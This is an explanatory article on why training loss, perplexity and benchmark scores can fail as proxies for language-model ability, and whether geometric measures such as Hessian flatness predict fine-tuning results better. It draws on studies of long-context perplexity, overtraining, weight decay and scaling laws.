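# What training loss and benchmark scores fail to measure in AI systems, and whether geometric measures do better

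## Loss, benchmark scores and the properties they stand for

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers judge these models mostly by their loss, which is the average penalty that training reduces, and by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Both are easy to obtain, but people usually care about other properties, such as whether a model will manage a task that nobody has tried on it, or whether it will still work on data unlike anything in its training. A quantity measured in place of the one people care about is called a proxy, and how useful a proxy is depends on how closely it correlates with that quantity.

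### Tokens, training and loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The penalty at that position, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 100% costs nothing, 50% costs 0.69 and 1% costs 4.6. The average over a text of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

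L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

The training algorithm, gradient descent, then changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that lower L. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as legal documents or instructions paired with good responses. Researchers usually use "pre-training loss" to mean the same average on general text that they held back from training.

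Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model with a perplexity of k is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among k options, and adds that a model can have low perplexity on a false statement. Both numbers are averages per token, so they depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer.

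### What an average leaves out

Suppose two models read the same four tokens. The first has a loss of 1 on each token and the second has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7, so both have a mean loss of 1.0. The first model gives each token a probability of 37%, whereas the second gives the first three tokens 90% each and the last one 2.5%. If the last token is the number that answers a question, and the other three are the wording around it, the second model will almost never produce the answer.

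Developers have often cited low perplexity on long text as evidence that a model can use all of it. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) computed each token's probability twice, once with all the preceding text as context and once with only a short stretch of it, such as 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 nats from the long context, meaning their probability rose more than sevenfold. The rest were about as easy or hard to predict without it. Ordinary perplexity averages over all tokens, so it hides the effect of the long context on the few that depend on it. On these reports, it had almost no correlation with scores on LongBench, a set of tasks on long documents. The researchers' version, LongPPL, averages only over the tokens that depend on the long context and leaves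 out those that stay improbable even with it. Its correlation with LongBench scores was −0.96.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, agree about averaging. They prove that if a transformer of a common type copies arbitrarily long strings of bits correctly and with near certainty, there are other strings, different in a single bit, that it copies wrongly while its average loss approaches zero. One bad token in a long enough string hardly moves the mean. They also find a fault that would remain with only one token to predict, because the loss mixes accuracy with confidence. Take a yes-or-no task and a model that is right with frequency a and always puts probability c on its own answer. Its loss is

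L = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a higher average loss, 0.93 nats, because each of its mistakes, though rarer, has a loss of 4.6 nats. Anyone who chooses between them by loss will therefore choose the less accurate model.

How often this matters depends on the data. The same researchers trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths it had trained on, up to 16 bits, loss and accuracy across the saved copies had a correlation of −0.94, so lower loss strongly predicted higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. This shows that higher loss can accompany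 higher accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the experiment used one small network on a task known to be hard for transformers, so it doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

### Benchmark scores and their errors

A benchmark score is in most cases the share of questions that a model answers correctly. MMLU, a widely used example, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to medicine. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that nobody sees. The score then estimates what the model would get on the whole pool, and for right-or-wrong questions its standard error is

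SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score and n the number of questions. A model that scores 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If a second model also scores around 80%, the standard error of the gap between them is about 2.5 points, so a lead of less than 5 points could well be chance.

The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so comparing two models question by question can cancel some of the noise. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, a lead of 3.5 points is enough in the example above. But many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, and these are not independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. Miller found that its correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

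Leaderboards mostly leave out these calculations. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for them, re-analyzes a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks are not statistically significant. A small standard error also doesn't prove that a test is good. It describes how much a score varies with which questions are drawn from the pool, and would be just as small if the whole pool tested the wrong thing.

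### What people want to know, and why they use these numbers

People try to infer several properties of a model from its loss or benchmark scores. Two are its ability on tasks outside the benchmark and its adaptability, meaning how much it gains from fine-tuning. A third is reliability, which matters when a job has many steps. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) treats the success rate on a job of p steps as the single-step score to the power p. On that assumption, a model that gets 80% of single steps right finishes a five-step job only 33% of the time. People who deploy models also want to know how they behave on unfamiliar data, and some researchers want to know the internal mechanism, meaning how a network arrives at its output.

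This last property is the furthest from what loss measures. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data yet compute their outputs differently, and will then behave differently on other data. The training data do not determine a single solution, which is called underspecification. The paper concludes that behavioral tests alone cannot give assurance about widely deployed, general systems. It is a position paper, and it also presents the opposing view that machine learning has come this far by trial and error and may be able to continue that way.

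Still, there are good reasons why loss became the usual proxy. It needs no questions and no answer key, only text, and it falls smoothly as developers spend more computation. Gundlach and colleagues use a fitted curve of the form

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation removes about 30% of whatever loss remains above 1.7, and no amount removes the 1.7. A developer can therefore forecast the loss of a large model before paying for it.

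Loss also tracks ability well under the right conditions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models from different organizations on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured loss in bits per character, so that models with different tokenizers could be compared, and used recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen. In each of the three areas, the relationship between loss and average score was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

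This result seems to conflict with the near-zero correlation for long documents, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues matched the text to the ability, using code for coding and mathematics papers for mathematics, and gave every model the same 1,900-token window, which was long enough for all their benchmarks. They left out long documents, and their main analysis covers only well-trained models before fine-tuning. The later *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) reexamines the question for code, arguing that code's strict syntax sets it apart from ordinary language. Gundlach and colleagues, who use loss as a proxy themselves, concede that a tiny difference in average loss may accompany a large difference in ability. For example, few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, but a model must have learned the rules of arithmetic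 to predict them.

Unlike loss, benchmark scores measure performance on a task directly, whatever tokenizer the model uses, and anyone can compute them for a model that provides only its answers and not its probabilities. People unfamiliar with nats, a unit of loss, can also understand a score of 80%.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can be reliable until people start to act on it. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is Goodhart's law. In machine learning, the pressure comes from optimization, either by training a model against a measure or by using the measure to choose among models. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways the link between proxy and goal can fail into four variants.

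- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, and whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who simply picks the tallest person will not get the best player.
- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage.
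- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that changes how the proxy and the goal are connected. A teacher drills pupils in general test-taking, and their marks on one test then predict their marks on another less well.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may be legend, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

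The basketball example comes from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which ranks the regressional variant as the mildest and the hardest to avoid. In this variant, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice, but it is less good than it looks. If true ability and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, half of a top scorer's lead over the average is luck. The causal variant could plausibly occur in AI. Developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to get high ratings from it. Longer answers may earn better ratings because they tend to be more informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this training could then make answers longer but no better.

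*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether heavily optimizing a proxy is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between the proxy and the goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. When very large gaps are not too rare, optimizing the proxy further can worsen performance on the goal.

### Four ways a number can fail

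Goodhart's law explains only some of the ways loss and benchmark scores fail. A measure can also fail because it doesn't vary with the property of interest, even when nobody has optimized anything. For example, two networks can have the same loss but different internal mechanisms.

Benchmark scores can also reach a ceiling. Once several models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark cannot distinguish between them, even if it distinguished well between earlier models.

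Benchmark scores can fail in a third way when developers optimize for them. Huang and colleagues cite a case in which developers added multiple-choice questions to the training data. The model gained more than 10 points on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU but did not improve on TriviaQA, which consists of general questions without answer options. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data, can also inflate scores. It can happen unintentionally because developers train on web data, which includes benchmarks.

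Finally, the scoring may be wrong because an answer key contains errors or an automatic test rejects a correct program. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that scores higher has reproduced some of the errors, which is a reason to suspect contamination.

These failures can occur together, but they need different repairs. Harder questions remove a ceiling on scores but don't correct a faulty answer key. Keeping the questions secret makes contamination less likely, but it doesn't help if the test never measured the intended property.

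### Weight space, the loss landscape and representation space

Some researchers have looked for better measures inside the network, and their proposals use two kinds of space. One is weight space, which has a dimension for each of the network's weights. A network with two weights is a point on a sheet of paper, with one weight giving its position across and the other its position up. A network with a billion weights is a point in a space of a billion dimensions. If we picture the loss at each point as the height of the ground there, we get the loss landscape, and gradient descent is a walk downhill on it.

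Low loss is rarely confined to a single setting of a network's weights. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by two weights, a and b, when the correct output is the input itself. Its loss is zero wherever a × b = 1, which is a curve of solutions. They all compute the same function, but the loss around them differs. Raising b by 0.1 makes the output 10% too large at a = 1 and b = 1, but doubles it at a = 10 and b = 0.1. Two well-known measures describe the loss around a solution. Flatness is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly, and the local learning coefficient expresses how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss goes down. The example also shows a reason for caution about flatness, which can differ between two solutions even when the network behaves identically at both.

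In large networks, the low-loss regions include solutions that compute different functions but agree on the training data. If the shape of the loss surface differs systematically between these solutions, a geometric measure could distinguish them even though their training loss is similar.

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation. This list is a point in representation space, which has one dimension for each number. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points, which may spread in every direction or lie close to a thin sheet. Effective rank measures how many directions the cloud spreads in significantly.

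### When one measure is more informative than another

A new measure is useful if it predicts something that existing measures miss, and does so on models that nobody used to construct it. Almost any number that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy, because accuracy changes too, so the correlation doesn't show that the measure adds anything to the loss. A better test is to compare models with the same loss and check whether the new measure separates those that do well after fine-tuning, or on unfamiliar data, from those that do badly. The models should be new because researchers can try many formulas. Someone who tries twenty formulas on ten networks will probably find one that fits, and can only tell whether the fit was luck by testing that formula on another network.

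LongPPL shows that a measure can do well in one setting and badly in another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares several measures across different ways of having a model write out its reasoning. For the model Gemma-3 4B, the rank correlation was 0.82 for ordinary perplexity and only 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. LongPPL's correction is designed for long documents, so there was little for it to correct in these short texts. Intrinsic dimensionality, a geometric measure, reached 0.93. It is roughly the smallest number of independent directions in weight space that training needs to learn a task. This result is promising, but it comes from one model in the setting for which the researchers proposed the measure.

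*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applies a stricter standard to measures meant to predict how well a network will do on unseen data. It requires them to work across the whole range of experimental settings, since a good average can hide settings in which a measure fails. Most of the measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, but all of them had difficulty predicting the effect of changes to the network's width or depth.

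## Language models whose fine-tuned performance does not follow their pre-training loss

Pre-training loss does not fully determine how well a language model adapts to a new task. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that models with the same loss differed by several percentage points after fine-tuning. The models were small and most of their training text was artificial, but later researchers found a similar mismatch in models with billions of parameters. In some cases, models with lower loss performed worse after fine-tuning.

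### Text with a known minimum loss

Even a perfect language model has a loss above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If a fair coin decides between two words, the best possible model gives each a probability of 50%, and its loss on that word is 0.69 nats. The average of this unavoidable loss is the entropy of the text. Nobody knows the entropy of natural English, so it is hard to tell whether two models with similar losses have both learned everything they can. Liu and colleagues therefore generated their own text in three ways.

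- A random grammar splits a starting symbol into two symbols, splits those again, and so on down to the tokens, so every sentence has a tree above it. The grammar has 50 symbols and 200 tokens, and the minimum loss is 3.196 nats.
- A hidden Markov model moves at random between 100 hidden states and emits one of 200 tokens at each step. The minimum loss is 3.758.
- OPT, a public language model, generated short passages from its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The researchers used the version with 125 million parameters, and the minimum loss is 1.865.

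They trained models with masked language modeling, a variant of next-token prediction in which the model predicts a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. They hid one token in each sentence. Because they knew the process that generated each dataset, they could calculate the correct probability of every possible token. They could also generate as much text as they needed, so the models could not improve their predictions by memorizing sentences.

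Cross-entropy loss is lowest only when a model's probabilities equal the correct ones, and a large enough network can come very close to them. Large, well-trained models therefore all approach the same minimum loss and give almost the same outputs, but their weights and representations can still differ.

The new tasks tested models on the hidden structure of the text. For the grammar, a model had to name the symbol that generated a stretch of 32 tokens (task A), 16 tokens (task B) or 8 tokens (task C). For the hidden Markov model, it had to name the hidden state at a given position. For the OPT text, the researchers used two standard language tests, one of which is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They mostly used linear probes, which train only a linear classifier on the frozen network's representations. They report that models with equal pre-training loss also perform differently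 when the whole network is fine-tuned.

### Three ways to get different models with the same loss

The first way was to keep training after the loss had stopped falling. Accuracy on the new tasks continued to rise. In runs with plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of text at each step, it rose by another 1.6 points on the grammar data and 4.0 points on the hidden Markov data.

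Among models already close to the minimum loss, the larger ones also had more useful representations. Increasing model size improved accuracy by 6.9 points on the grammar data, 4.5 on the hidden Markov data and 2.0 on the OPT text.

The third way was to deliberately make the network worse at the new task. During pre-training, the researchers repeatedly fitted a linear classifier for the new task on some labeled examples. They then changed the network so that this classifier did worse on other examples, while still training the network to predict hidden tokens. The resulting transformer, with 235 million parameters, had almost the same loss as a normally trained one, but its representations were worse for the new tasks.

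The researchers also tested a hypothetical model they call a look-up table. It stores the correct probabilities for every possible sentence, and it represents a hidden token as the list of 200 correct probabilities. Its last layer passes this list on unchanged, so the model has the lowest possible loss. The researchers calculated the probabilities themselves and trained the linear classifier on them, so they didn't need to build the network.

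| Model, on the grammar data | Pre-training loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the lowest loss and the worst results. A normally trained transformer must therefore hold information about the grammar in a form that is easier to use than the probabilities, although the loss doesn't reward this. On task B, the sabotaged model did worse than a normally trained one with only 9 million parameters. The sabotaged model and the look-up table are contrived, so they prove only that fine-tuned performance can fail to follow pre-training loss. The effects of size and longer training are more worrying in practice, because nobody was trying to produce them.

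### The Hessian and why training drifts toward flat minima

Liu and colleagues explain these differences by the shape of the loss landscape around each model. The relevant object is the Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each weight. At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero, and the Hessian describes how fast the loss rises when the weights change by small amounts δ:

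L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ × Σ H(i, j) δ(i) δ(j)

If the changes are independent random noise with variance σ², the terms for pairs of different weights average to zero. The expected rise in loss is then ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H), which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The minimum is flat if the trace is small, because random changes then raise the loss only slightly, and sharp if the trace is large.

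A network with 235 million weights has a Hessian with about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, too many to write down. Near the minimum loss, though, its trace equals the average squared length of the gradient of a token's log probability, where the token is drawn from the model's own predictions. The researchers could therefore estimate the trace by sampling 10,000 sentences, each with a gap, and drawing 50 tokens for each gap.

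They also prove that stochastic gradient descent moves toward flatter minima. In language modeling, random differences between batches keep moving the weights, because even a perfect model gives the correct token less than 100% probability. At a minimum of the loss, these movements average to zero, and the weights jitter around that minimum. In a classification task that a network can learn perfectly, the differences stop moving the weights once every answer is right.

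The minima can be pictured as the level floor of a long valley. The jitter keeps moving the weights a little way up the walls, and gradient descent brings them back down. Where the valley is narrowing, the walls slope partly toward its wider end, so each return also moves the weights slightly in that direction. Over many steps, the weights drift along the floor to where the valley is wide. For a very small learning rate η, which is the size of each step, the theorem describes the drift over roughly 1/η² steps as

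dθ/dt = −¼ × the gradient of Tr(H) along the valley floor

According to the theorem, training starts to reduce the trace once the loss can fall no further. The theorem assumes that the minima form one smooth, connected surface and that training starts on that surface. It covers plain stochastic gradient descent, but many of the models in the paper used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

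The measurements are consistent with this account. On task C, the normally trained transformer had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the sabotaged one. Across grammar models of increasing size, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. To compare sizes fairly, the researchers treated each small network as a special case of a large one, with its weights copied to fill the extra places. In the long runs with plain stochastic gradient descent, the trace fell as accuracy rose.

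None of this explains why a flat minimum should have better representations. Liu and colleagues prove that it does in one toy case, but no comparable proof exists for ordinary language. In the toy case, a one-layer transformer fills in a missing bracket in a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can use two neurons that compute the difference between the two counts, or many random neurons whose contributions partly cancel. Both solutions fill in the bracket perfectly, but the cancellation increases the trace. The flattest solution therefore computes the difference, so it also solves a new task that asks for the difference in arbitrary strings.

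### The rescaling objection

The earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by two weights shows a well-known weakness of flatness. If we call the weights w₁ and w₂, the network's loss is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²

At a minimum of the loss, the second derivative is 2w₂² with respect to w₁ and 2w₁² with respect to w₂, so the trace is 2(w₁² + w₂²). At (1, 1) it is 4. At (10, 0.1) it is 2 × (100 + 0.01), or about 200, although the model computes the same function. We can make the trace as large as we like by raising one weight and lowering the other in proportion.

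Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the same is possible in a large family of real networks. These networks use rectifiers, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling a rectifier's input doubles its output, so one can multiply the weights of one layer by any positive number, divide those of the next layer by it, and leave the function unchanged. For any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, there is thus an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large trace. An older definition, which measures flatness by the volume of the connected region of low loss around a minimum, fails differently: in a network with one hidden layer of rectifiers, this volume is infinite at practically every minimum. (The local learning coefficient, which also starts from the volume of low-loss weights, is unaffected by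 rescaling.)

The objection refutes the claim that flatness in itself makes a network generalize, because a sharp minimum can be the same function as a flat one and so perform exactly as well. A trace is therefore uninformative unless one knows how the network's weights are arranged, and comparing traces between different architectures can mislead.

Despite this objection, a correlation could still hold among the networks that training produces. Someone has to construct the rescaled copies, and the argument doesn't imply that gradient descent would reach them. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalize well have tended to be flatter. In the example with two weights, the trace is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the kind of noise Liu and colleagues analyze would move the weights from (10, 0.1) back toward (1, 1).

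Rescaling also matters less for fine-tuning than for generalization because it changes how the network responds to training. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the Hessian, so the objection would apply equally to training by gradient descent. Suppose we fine-tune the network to output 1.1 times its input, with a learning rate of 0.01. From weights of (1, 1), the first step changes their product from 1 to 1.004, which is slightly closer to the target. From (10, 0.1), the first step changes the product from 1 to 1.2, which is as far above the target as 1 was below it. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore respond very differently to the same fine-tuning, and the trace reflects this difference.

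### More pre-training, worse fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in public models trained on real text. The developers of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, released copies from different stages of its pre-training. The final copy was trained on 3 trillion tokens, about 3,000 per parameter, whereas a common rule for the best use of computation is 20 per parameter. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

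Before fine-tuning, the models trained on more text always performed better. After fine-tuning, the model trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It performed about as well as a model trained on half as much text. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

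They explain this by saying that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pre-training continues. In much smaller models of 15 to 90 million parameters, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much perplexity rose on general web text. The longer a model had trained, the more its perplexity rose. Pre-training improves a model quickly at first and slowly later, so the harm from the noise eventually grows faster than the model improves. From then on, further pre-training makes the perturbed model worse even though the unperturbed one still gets better. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and with a fixed learning rate it followed the same pattern.

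A simple linear network shows how this can happen. It learns strong features of the data first and weaker ones later. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which raises the expected loss by 2dγ²s, where d is the network's width and γ the size of the noise. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning each one raises the perturbed network's expected loss overall.

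A smaller learning rate in fine-tuning changes the weights less and so does less damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. Overtraining does not appear in practice if models with longer pre-training can learn the task at much lower learning rates. If the best learning rate falls only slowly as pre-training gets longer, the model may improve at the new task while losing general ability.

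### Why longer training can have opposite effects

Liu and colleagues found that longer training made models flatter and improved their performance, but Springer and colleagues found that it made models more sensitive to random noise and hurt their performance. The trace measures something close to this sensitivity, so the results seem to conflict. Springer and colleagues reply that large models rarely reach the minimum loss on web text, so Liu and colleagues' finding about models that did reach it may not apply to them.

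Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, have a more specific explanation. Gradient descent is stable only where the curvature of the loss is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Where the curvature is higher, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharp regions, meaning those with high curvature. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pre-training to reduce the loss, and the weights can then settle in sharper regions. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pre-training, sharpness was steady until the learning rate began to fall and then rose steeply. At the same point, SmolLM3-3B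 began to lose more of its general ability when fine-tuned.

This would fit the older result, since Liu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up in the runs where the trace fell. But it is probably not the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues knew that the OLMo copies had different learning rates, so they lowered the rate to zero in all their own small training runs, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. Rofin and colleagues also say their evidence is correlational and does not prove that the falling learning rate causes sharpness.

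In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with several learning-rate schedules. The schedule that never lowered the learning rate gave a higher pre-training loss than the best alternative, by 0.071 for the small model and 0.127 for the large one. After fine-tuning, however, the models trained with it had the best average on three benchmarks, by 0.3 and 1.1 points. They were also in flatter regions of the loss landscape, but the schedule changes other things besides flatness, so this doesn't show that flatness produced the gain.

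*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) intervenes more directly, by penalizing sharpness during a short phase added late in the pre-training of OLMo2-1B. The model then lost less of its earlier ability when fine-tuned on two mathematics datasets and a set of general instructions, but not when fine-tuned on texts about music. Flatness therefore seems to reduce forgetting in some kinds of fine-tuning but not others, and the reason is still unclear.

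The penalty for long pre-training also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returns to the OLMo-1B copies and replaces the abrupt switch from pre-training to fine-tuning with a smoother one. This shrank or removed the penalty, and on one of two instruction datasets the best result came from the last copy, which should have been the most overtrained. Therefore, no measurement of the pre-trained model alone could fully predict overtraining.

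### Weight decay

Developers choose many pre-training settings by looking for the lowest loss. One of them is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, the fraction is 0.003%. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models that differed only in weight decay and then fine-tuned them. The table compares the weight decay that gave the lowest pre-training loss with the one that gave the best average score on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

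| Model | Tokens per parameter | Lowest loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the setting with the lowest loss was not the best one for fine-tuning. The OLMo-2 model with the longer training is the clearest example. Its loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, yet both models with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

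Han and colleagues examined the models' internals to explain the improvement. With more weight decay, a linear classifier like the probes Liu and colleagues used could predict the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the models' representations. The models also fitted their training text less closely, and some of their attention matrices used fewer directions. They present these as possible explanations and did not test whether any of them causes the improvement. Flatness may not explain it, since *Flatness is a False Friend* argues that methods that shrink the weights should make minima sharper.

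### Tests in which flatness did not help

Chemical language models provide an independent test of both loss and flatness. These models read molecules written as strings of symbols, such as CCO for ethanol, and can be fine-tuned to predict properties such as toxicity or solubility. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pre-trained such models on up to 42 billion tokens and tested them on 36 prediction tasks. Larger models had lower loss and did better on most tasks. Longer training also lowered the loss, but fine-tuned performance soon stopped improving. With linear probes, lower loss during training was associated with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks.

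Sagawa and Kojima also measured the trace of the Hessian throughout training. They kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up, and the trace fell almost steadily, as the theory predicts for a constant rate. Fine-tuned performance did not keep improving, as it should have if a smaller trace meant better transfer. Across tasks, the correlation between the trace and fine-tuned performance ranged from negative to positive. The trace and the pre-training loss are each a single number for each saved model, so neither can predict that the model will get better at one task and worse at another.

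Training with a constant learning rate led to flatter minima in these models, but models with flatter minima did not reliably transfer better.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a large study of language models, is similarly discouraging. It covers models from two families, fine-tuned on four commercial datasets. When the model, dataset and training method were fixed, loss on held-out examples of the new task predicted the ranking of results by quality reasonably well, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. Among models with the same loss, flatness did not reliably predict quality. However, the Muon optimizer, which found flatter minima on all four datasets, preserved more of the models' general ability to follow instructions, while quality on the new tasks was about the same.

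Flatness may therefore be more useful for predicting what a model will forget than how well it will learn. This would fit the findings on overtraining, which mostly concern lost general ability. But forgetting cannot explain the linear-probe results of Liu and colleagues, because a frozen network cannot forget. In those experiments, flatter models must also have had better representations, which was evidently not true of the chemical models.

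### How large the effects are

These exceptions are small compared with the overall benefit of pre-training. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) offers a comparison from another field, the analysis of electroencephalograms (EEG), which record the brain's electrical activity. It reports results on 23 tasks, such as identifying sleep stages. A small network that started from random weights reached an average accuracy of 44.7%, and a pre-trained network of the same size reached 54.7%. In a larger network, the last 20 of 50 passes through the data lowered the pre-training loss from 6.214 to 6.079, but accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.1% to 57.1%. The 59.1% is the best result from several saved copies, which somewhat exaggerates the decline. The decline is therefore at most about a fifth of the 10 points that pre-training added in the smaller network.

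The effects in language models are of a similar size, at two or three percent for OLMo-1B and about one point or less for the learning-rate schedule. Han and colleagues find that lower loss still tends to go with better fine-tuned results among models that differ only in weight decay, though each group has ten models or fewer. The link is much stronger across models that differ widely in size and training, where Huang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 before fine-tuning. Forecasts of task scores from loss depend on this broad trend, and the exceptions arise among models with similar losses.

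Even a small difference in loss can take a lot of computation to remove. Two of the OLMo-2 models have losses of 2.706 and 2.609. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues use, going from the higher loss to the lower one would take nearly twice the computation. This is only a rough guide, because the curve describes other models and other text. But it suggests that a developer could use much more computation to lower the loss and get a model that is worse after fine-tuning.

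It is unclear whether the effects shrink in larger models. Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Han and colleagues expect that in very large models, a much lower loss may matter more than adaptability. But the advantage of a constant learning rate was greater at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

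## Predicting task performance from loss

Developers want to know how well a large model will perform on particular tasks before they pay to train it. They can train small models first, but these often do no better than chance on hard tasks, which leaves no trend to extend. Loss falls smoothly even in small models, so many developers first predict the loss from the planned computation, then predict task accuracy from the loss. Researchers call formulas of this kind downstream scaling laws. They work only if accuracy follows loss closely across models of very different sizes.

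### The two-step forecast

The first step uses a power law, like the curve that Gundlach and colleagues use. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the most common form, which depends on the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Developers fit the five constants to small models and then calculate the loss of a large one. The second step usually takes a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

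accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most accuracy can rise above b, L₀ is the loss at which half of that rise has happened, and k sets the steepness of the curve. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), Meta forecast the multiple-choice scores of its Llama 3 models this way, but used the loss on the correct answer instead of the loss on general text.

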